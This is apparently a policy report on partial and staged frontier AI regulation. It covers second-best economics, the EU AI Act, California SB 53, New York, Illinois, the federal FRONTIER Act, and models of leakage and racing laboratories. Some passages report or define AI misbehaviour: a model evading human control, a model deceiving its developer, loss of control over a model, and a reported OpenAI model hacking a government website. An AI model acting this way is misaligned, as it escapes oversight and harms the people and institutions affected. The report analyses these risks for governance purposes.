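# Staged and partial regulation of frontier AI: how coverage, thresholds and timing affect safety and welfare

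## What staged and partial regulation is, and how to judge its effects

Partial regulation of frontier AI means rules that cover only some of the developers, layers of the supply chain or safety-relevant choices that cause the risk. Staged regulation means rules that take effect in steps, each adding developers or duties. The two often go together, as when a legislature starts with the largest firms, or with duties that cost little, and plans to extend the rule later. The extension does not always happen. Laws on frontier AI in the European Union and in American states are incomplete in one or both of these ways, so the practical question is how an incomplete rule affects safety and welfare compared with the alternatives available to legislators.

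### The models and the firms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A developer trains a foundation model, or general-purpose model, on broad data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition covers models that only might have such capabilities, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. It leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules. The paper calls the definition too imprecise for a statute and suggests starting with models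 whose training took a very large amount of computation.

A model maker is a firm that trains a general-purpose model on which others build. An application firm adapts such a model to a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) makes the same distinction between "generalists" and "domain specialists". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, as the application firm, has to deal with the angry customer, but the fault may lie in the model it bought. One company can do both jobs, as OpenAI does by training its GPT models and running ChatGPT, a product built on them.

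### Four ways for a rule to be incomplete

A complete rule would bind every developer whose models can cause serious harm, at both layers of the supply chain, for every choice that affects safety, starting now. It is a benchmark for actual rules, which can fall short of it in four ways.

A rule can leave out some developers. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Such a rule would not cover a smaller laboratory with a slightly weaker model.

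A rule can also cover one layer of the supply chain and skip the other. For example, a health regulator might require every clinic's chatbot to pass a safety test but require nothing of the company that trained the underlying model. This design fits a common argument against frontier rules, described in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. Laufer and colleagues compare four options for a minimum safety standard, which could apply to neither layer, to the model maker, to the application firm, or to both. They warn that regulating only model makers can leave application firms free to sell risky products, while regulating only application firms burdens small companies and can miss the firms with the most influence over the technology's direction.

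Regulation can also be partial in the duties it imposes. Anderljung and colleagues want frontier regulation to include safety standards, reporting that lets regulators see what developers are doing, and some way to enforce the standards. A law that included only the reporting requirement would make a developer disclose its test results but leave it free to release the model whatever the results were.

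The remaining gap is in when the rules take effect. A statute passed this year might require tests of new models from next year, but allow another three years before requiring them for models already on sale. Dates also distinguish staged rules from those that are only partial. A law that covers the five largest developers is staged if it sets a date for covering the rest. Without such a date it is only partial, even if its sponsors hope to extend it.

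Most laws combine several of these gaps, and the text of a law does not show how much a gap matters. For example, a threshold that excludes only developers whose models cannot do serious harm does not reduce safety.

### Why developers may invest too little in safety

Gaps in the rules would hardly matter if developers already spent the right amount on safety, but there are two standard reasons to doubt that they do.

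One is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a test costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $45 million would have fallen on strangers. The developer would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it has a reason to skip the test. If it does, everyone together is $40 million worse off. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on others and the firm causing it does not take it into account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims. Courts could in principle make the developer pay, but in practice it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across model makers, application firms and users.

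The other reason is the pressure to be first. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and Bengio and colleagues note that governments can face the same trade-off with each other. This pressure differs from the externality because it exists only among rivals, whereas even a firm with no competitors will ignore harm to strangers. Every rival might prefer that all slow down together, but none wants to slow down alone. Formal models of AI races therefore give a large role to common rules that bind every competing developer at the same time.

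Tsoy points to another reason a model maker may underinvest in safety, this one within the supply chain. The model maker pays for the safety work, but its business customers get part of the benefit, and their fees may not return enough of it to make the work worthwhile.

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since accidents damage their reputations and drive away customers. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts remained voluntary, though, and there is little evidence on how well they work over time. Developers' incentives give reason to expect that they will still take too little care, but are little help in estimating the size of the shortfall.

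### Counting benefits, costs and harm

Rules that push developers towards more safety cost something too, so a judgement about them needs a common account. Welfare here means the benefits from AI minus compliance costs and expected harm, with everyone affected included. Over several periods it is a sum:

W = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ − Hₜ)

In each period t, B is the benefits people get from AI, C is what firms spend on compliance, and H is expected harm, which is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. If a rule delays a useful product, the loss reduces B, and including it in C as well would count it twice. A fuller version would also discount later periods.

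The sum runs over periods because a staged rule's losses and gains fall in different years, and because some harm lasts. An accident that closes hospitals for a week does most of its damage in that week, while one that destroys trust in medical AI takes away benefits in every later year.

Counting everyone's welfare is also a choice. Tsoy uses "market welfare", a measure centred on economic outcomes, and studies lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice. That measure suits a travel agency's chatbot. It would be too narrow for a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, because most of the people who fall ill would have bought nothing in the AI market.

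Safety enters this account only through H, so safety can rise while welfare falls. Suppose a rule delays every new model by a year, reducing expected harm by 3 and users' benefits by 8. Safety rises, but welfare falls by 5, even before counting compliance costs. Conversely, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) constructs an economy in which some expansions of AI capacity increase risk but still raise welfare, because a gain that works through prices outweighs the added risk.

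Safety and welfare conflict less often when H is large. For someone who puts a substantial probability on catastrophe, H outweighs the other terms, so nearly anything that raises safety also raises welfare. Someone who expects mostly small and reparable harms will see frequent conflicts between the two. Anderljung and colleagues take the severe risks seriously, but still warn about both overregulation that stifles innovation and rules that arrive too slowly for the pace of the technology.

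### The theorem of the second best

A partial rule may not raise welfare, even if a complete one would. Economic policy long rested on the assumption that it was worth correcting markets one at a time. That changed in 1956, when Lipsey and Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best* (reprinted with corrections in 1973).

The theorem applies when the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, even if a government could do so. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking a chocolate cake and finding no chocolate in the house. It is better to pick another recipe or go to the bakery than to follow the rest of the original recipe.

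A polluting monopolist provides a numerical example. Suppose the price customers will pay is 10 minus the quantity on sale, and each unit costs 2 to make. There are two distortions, because the firm restricts output to keep its price up and each unit harms the neighbours. The textbook cure for the pollution is a tax equal to the harm per unit, and the cure for the monopoly is competition, which would push the price down to cost plus tax.

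| Harm per unit | Correction | Output | Total harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | Tax only | 3 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | Tax and competition | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 6 | None | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 | Tax only | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Tax and competition | 2 | 12 | 2 |

When the harm is 2 per unit, the tax alone reduces welfare, because the monopolist was already producing too little and the tax cuts output further. When the harm is 6, the same tax raises welfare. In the first case, the best outcome also has more total harm than the starting point, so improving welfare again means less safety. According to the encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best*, the right direction for a correction depends on the whole structure of the economy and on how the distortions relate to the rest of it.

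Piecemeal reforms can still be judged one at a time under a condition that Schwarz summarises in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*: both the value of the outcomes and the constraints on them must be separable. Roughly, how much one thing matters, and how much of it is available, must not depend on the others. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) separates the mathematics from its economic setting so that it can apply elsewhere. For AI, this means that if an unregulated developer behaves the same way whatever happens to its regulated rival, a legislator can judge a rule by its effect on the regulated firm alone. If the unregulated developer takes the rival's customers or hurries its own release, that judgement can be wrong. Judging any incomplete rule therefore requires examining how the part it leaves out responds.

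Lipsey (2017) argues in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that the theorem is a warning against applying the rules of an ideal economy one market at a time. He rejects some readers' conclusion that governments should do nothing until they can fix everything, and says he would never have given anyone policy advice if he had believed it.

Lipsey also rejects a more interventionist default. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed that a government should follow the ideal rule in a market even if it does not know how other distortions affect that market. Lipsey replies that Ng's proof works only if the ideal rule already holds at the start, which it hardly ever does in real economies. Welfare rises more slowly as policy nears the best achievable setting, so a small step towards that setting gains slightly less than an equal step away loses. A regulator who cannot tell which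 direction is better therefore loses on average by taking a small step. A large move to the ideal rule might raise or lower welfare, and the theory gives no way to tell which.

Uncertainty that deep is unusual. Lipsey agrees with Ng that governments should tax heavy polluters without first tracing every connection to the rest of the economy. The theorem means we cannot presume that a partial correction helps, but it does not show that partial corrections hurt. An opponent who cites it against a partial AI rule still has to explain what harm the rule would do.

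It also doesn't show that getting closer to an ideal is a mistake. Schwarz argues that whether it is depends on how we measure closeness. A rule that binds nine out of ten developers is nearly complete in coverage, but if the tenth takes over the dangerous work, welfare may still be far from what a complete rule would achieve.

### Three comparisons

People who disagree about a partial rule are often comparing it with different alternatives. The main alternatives are no rule, a complete rule now, and a complete rule later.

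Comparing the partial rule with no rule shows whether it is worth having. It also shows whether the rule backfires, meaning that it leaves safety lower than it would be with no rule. Comparing the partial rule with a complete rule adopted now shows what difference the gaps make. The complete rule is not necessarily better, because covering small developers whose models can do little damage adds compliance costs and prevents almost no harm.

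A partial rule is hardest to compare with a later complete rule, because the result depends on when the complete rule is adopted. Suppose welfare is 10 a year with no rule, 12 with a partial rule and 15 with a complete one. Over five years, the partial rule gives a total of 60. Having no rule for two years and then adopting the complete one gives 65, but if the wait is four years, the total is only 55. The best of these options is to adopt the partial rule at once and replace it with the complete one after two years, which gives 69. But if the partial rule reduces the pressure for further legislation, and the complete rule comes after four years, the total is 63. That is less than the 65 the legislature would have achieved by having no rule for two years and then adopting the complete one.

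Those figures are based on the assumption that the complete rule would be equally good whenever it came. A later rule might be better because its drafters will know more. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

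## How frontier AI laws are staged at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI. The EU's law and California's are in force, while New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. A bill in Congress would override much of the states' legislation. The White House and six companies also have a voluntary accord. The Australian government has announced mandatory duties but has not yet published a draft law.

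Most of these measures sort developers by a threshold, the level of some quantity above which a rule applies. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The state laws add the developer's annual revenue, and the federal bill adds the developer's spending on AI.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
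|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the heavier tier | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Release and incident reports for all; a public safety framework for larger firms | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, larger firms only | In force |
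| New York RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | Close to California's, with incident reports in 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation; accounts differ on later ones | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two thresholds | Close to California's, plus an annual outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports for all; framework and audit for large firms; licensed assessors for very large ones | Framework and audit one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bill in committee, under revision |
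| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Voluntary |
| Australian duties | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; no threshold yet | Security, risk management, outside evaluation, incident reports, public frameworks | None set | "Significant", no sum given | Announced, no draft law |

### The EU AI Act

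The EU's AI Act has the widest coverage of the laws in force. It puts some duties on nearly every maker of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, giving information to firms that build applications on the model, and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their makers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

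The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a model maker can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold without a new law.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, a model maker that ignored its duties broke the law but did not risk a Commission fine. The Commission can now fine firms and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

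### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year.

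Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

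A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the firm tests for dangerous capabilities, responds when it finds them, keeps outsiders from stealing the model and manages the risks of using the model internally. The firm must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each release and normally sends the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months.

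None of this sets a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a regulated firm must reach. The firm writes its own framework, and the state can fine the firm for departing from it. The firm may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that makes intimate images of people without their consent would fall outside this definition, however many people it harmed.

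SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers only some of the duties it gives large ones, and its civil penalties apply only to large developers. Employees of smaller developers can still sue over retaliation.

SB 53 sets no date for extending its coverage. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but any update would require the legislature to act. Under this report's definitions, SB 53 is therefore a partial rule with a built-in review rather than a staged rule.

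### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same design as California's law but took longer to negotiate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* explains that her approval depended on those amendments, which brought the Act closer to California's. The Act has the same 10^26 threshold (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*) and the same $500 million threshold for larger firms (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

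New York's law differs from California's mostly in reporting and administration. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version exempts academic research and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the Act, and large developers must file disclosure statements and contribute to the cost of administration.

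Sources disagree about the maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act. The bill summary on BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking site, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives $1 million per violation. The difference matters mainly for a firm that breaks the law repeatedly.

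Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, with stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and a ban on local AI regulation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

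The main addition in SB 315 is an annual audit, for which a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Neither of the other state laws requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, as does the framework duty, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

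That makes Illinois the clearest American case of staging by duty. The delay to the framework probably matters little, because a developer large enough to need one in Illinois should already have published one under California's SB 53. The delay to the audits matters more, since no other state requires them. The argument for waiting is that the new industry of AI auditors needs time to grow. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 for this reason. The enacted law has no audit duty, so Illinois will test whether there are enough competent auditors, two years before California had planned to.

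### One developer from 2026 to 2028

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, releases it in March 2026, and offers it in the EU and all three states. The state laws apply only above 10^26 FLOP. The developer's revenue is $300 million in both 2025 and 2026, then $600 million in 2027.

In the EU, the firm must meet the heavier duties from the day of release, whatever its revenue, because its model is at twenty times the threshold. In California, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the short release report, report incidents within 15 days, and follow the rules on misleading statements and whistleblowers. It does not need a safety framework and faces no fine under SB 53's penalty section.

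From 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine the developer, though its EU duties stay the same. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of the developer's $300 million annual turnover ($9 million).

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The firm's 2026 revenue keeps it in the lower tier in both states, so the largest practical change may be to its incident reporting. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, so when both laws cover an incident, the firm can no longer wait 15 days before telling any state.

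Suppose the firm's revenue for the year passes $500 million in October 2027. Nothing changes that month, because California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. On 1 January 2028 the firm becomes a large frontier developer there and must have a published framework that it follows. SB 53 gives it no extra time to write one, though it will have known from its accounts for some months that it would need to. It must also start sending California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and it can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. The same revenue brings it into New York's higher tier. In Illinois it reaches the higher tier on the day the framework and audit duties start.

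The model may be the same one the developer released in March 2026. The higher tier depends on the firm's revenue, so a firm with dangerous models and few customers can stay below it for years. A takeover could move it up at once, though, because California counts the revenue of affiliates. If a company with $2 billion in sales had bought this developer in 2026, the developer would have needed a framework even if its own revenue had not grown.

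### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the federal bill together, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it measures size differently. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

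The developer in the example would therefore already count as large under the federal bill with revenue of $300 million a year, if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A firm with $600 million in revenue and only $700 million of AI spending would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. Spending seems a better guide to risk than revenue, since a well-funded laboratory can build a very capable model before it has much revenue.

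All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to write a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and undergo an annual audit of whether they had followed the framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the framework and the firm's practices were good enough and report at least every six months. This requirement comes closer to a safety floor than anything in the state laws.

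The law sets an unusual standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the welfare account given earlier, but a firm can pass without doing all the safety work worth doing. A model with benefits of 100 and expected harm of 90 would pass, even if spending another 5 could cut the harm to 20.

The federal bill also counts more events as incidents than California does. In California, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The federal bill drops that condition, so it would cover a loss of control that hurt nobody. In California, such an event would be reportable only under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

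Its fines run to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. None of the three state laws relies on a comparable power to stop a model.

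Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If training became so efficient that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The EU could cover such a model more easily, because the Commission can designate smaller models.

### Preemption and the bill's prospects

The bill's most disputed provision would preempt, or override, some state laws. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the clause covers existing laws, but Trahan's office says it is aimed at the statutes in California, New York and Illinois.

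If the federal bill does displace state laws, it could do so before its own framework and audit duties begin. The preemption clause has no delayed start, while those duties would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. Until then, a large developer might have no legal duty to have a framework. It would still have to publish a report with each new model, because the bill does not delay that duty.

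The clause has no end date either. Under an earlier discussion draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June as part of a larger package, a ban on state laws on AI development would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress has resisted broad preemption before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

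In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would make the federal law a minimum for the states by preempting only less stringent state laws, whereas the July text makes it a ceiling in the areas it covers. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again in the next one.

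### The White House Accord and Australia's plan

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Some of its commitments come sooner than legal requirements, since no state will require an outside audit before 2028, but they apply only to developers that signed.

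On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced plans to require every "frontier AI" company that wants to operate there to secure its models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no threshold or starting date. The government promised "significant penalties" from a new regulator but did not specify amounts.

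Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator followed the disclosure in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the government also accepted a review's proposal for a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. That would go further than the American state laws, under which a large developer is mainly liable for failing to publish, report or keep to its own framework.

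In its final report, published since then, a parliamentary committee envisages evaluators working inside AI laboratories with the kind of access employees have, and suggests that firms training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law. Until the government publishes a threshold, a developer with $300 million in revenue cannot tell whether it will have to give evaluators this access.

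## Rules that bind some developers and not their rivals

A rule that binds only some developers also changes how customers and exempt developers behave. Customers may leave a regulated developer for an exempt one. An exempt developer may speed up because a regulated rival has slowed down, but it may also slow down itself or copy the safety methods the rule forced on its rival. Whether a partial rule backfires depends on the size of these responses.

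### When customers move to an exempt firm

Leakage is the movement of activity, and its harm, from regulated to unregulated firms. A simple example is a market of fixed size with one regulated firm and one exempt firm. The regulated firm has a market share s, and the rule cuts its harm per unit sold from h to h′. A share m of the market then moves to the exempt firm, which does harm u per unit.

If no customers moved, the rule would save s × (h − h′). Each unit that moves gives back part of the saving, because it now does harm u instead of h′, so leakage adds m × (u − h′). As long as the exempt firm does more harm per unit than the regulated one does under the rule, total harm rises only if

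m/s > (h − h′)/(u − h′)

The left side is the fraction of the regulated firm's business that leaves. Suppose the firm has half the market (s = 50) and the rule cuts its harm per unit from 4 to 2. The table shows the total harm from 100 units when the exempt firm is dangerous and when it is as safe as the regulated firm was before the rule.

| Share that moves (points) | Total harm if u = 8 | Total harm if u = 4 |
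|---|---|---|
| No rule | 600 | 400 |
| 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 10 | 560 | 320 |
| 25 | 650 | 350 |
| 50 | 800 | 400 |

With the dangerous rival, the rule increases total harm if more than 16.7 percentage points of market share, a third of the regulated firm's business, move to that rival. With the safer rival, the rule cannot increase total harm, because even if every customer left the regulated firm, harm would only return to its original level.

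The second result holds generally. A firm cannot lose more than all its business, so m/s cannot exceed 1, and harm can rise only if u is greater than h, meaning that the exempt firm is more dangerous than the regulated firm was before the rule. Leakage may reduce the benefit of a law that exempts small developers with weak models, but in this example it can't make the law worse than no rule. It can do so if the law exempts a careless developer with an equally capable model.

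Power stations are a better-studied case. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009), Meredith Fowlie modelled a market with a few large sellers, some of them exempt from the rules. She then simulated California's electricity industry under two versions of a greenhouse gas cap-and-trade scheme, one covering all producers and one exempting those outside the state. The incomplete scheme achieved about a third of the complete scheme's emissions reductions, at more than twice the cost per ton. Leakage therefore removed most of the benefit, but emissions were still no higher than they would have been with no rule.

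In Fowlie's theory, a partial rule can also raise emissions above their level with no rule if the regulated firms are cleaner than the exempt ones, as in the left-hand column above. If the regulated firms are dirtier, it can cut emissions by more than a complete rule would, because business moves to cleaner producers.

Her numbers come from a simulation, and AI customers could be either less or more likely than electricity buyers to switch to unregulated suppliers. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, while AI customers may prefer a particular model enough to stay with a regulated developer. But transmission lines limit how much power a state can import, and nothing similar limits how many customers can reach a rival's model over the internet.

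### When rivals compete on speed

The leakage condition suits harms that grow with use, such as bad advice from chatbots. Catastrophic risk may depend more on how fast the leading laboratories advance and whether safety research keeps up. If so, an exempt laboratory can increase the risk even if it takes no customers from regulated rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in such a race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses only what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

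Cutting a laboratory's research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1. The delay is limited because computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

The danger comes from having a capable model in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks, so each month of delay removes about 8% of the danger still to come. It also adds some danger, because people spend longer exposed to existing models. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety research is productive enough. Gan finds that if laboratories learned nothing from this research, they would not slow down even under a common rule.

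The externality and the pressure to be first both make the laboratories go too fast. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three, but each counts only its own loss. They also compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

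Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the smallest cut in danger that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the only cost of waiting is that profits come later, so the hurdle is the monthly discount rate, r. For a laboratory acting alone, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The racing laboratory therefore wants a cut of about 8.3% before it will wait a month, while 0.25% is enough under a common rule.

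When the laboratories race, they put half their computing power into research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits extends the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. It nearly halts capability research, limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

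None of these is the best outcome for society, because Gan's calculation leaves out what customers gain from new models and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. The first omission understates the harm from delay, and the second understates the benefit.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three laboratories slows down and the other two respond freely. The calculation again starts from a research share of 50% and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

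| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one restrained | Catastrophe, all restrained | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Here a partial rule is much better than none and much worse than a complete one. A laboratory that has fallen far behind is less of a threat, so the other two gain less from another month's lead and slow down a little. But Gan finds that if the prize is small compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, rivals speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

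Most of the improvement comes from the restrained laboratory itself. The figures imply that the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen from 75% to about 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%. Binding a second laboratory at 0.06% while the third stayed at 50% would lower it to about 39%, and binding the third as well lowers it to 6%.

Binding the last laboratory therefore reduces the risk more than binding the first, although all three start out equally dangerous, because removing one danger helps less when another is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. An exempt laboratory could also respond by racing harder. If the third laboratory put the maximum 95% into research while the other two were bound, the chance of catastrophe would be about 45%.

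These results depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts of what a law would do. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are not estimates. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose it. From these inputs, the model calculates the 69 months and the effects of one laboratory's restraint. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

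The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes three laboratories settle on a 50% research share. Each month with a capable model is so dangerous that getting through the period quickly avoids a lot of exposure, and a laboratory does better by going at full speed or almost stopping. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although the surveys were not specifically about a fast takeoff.

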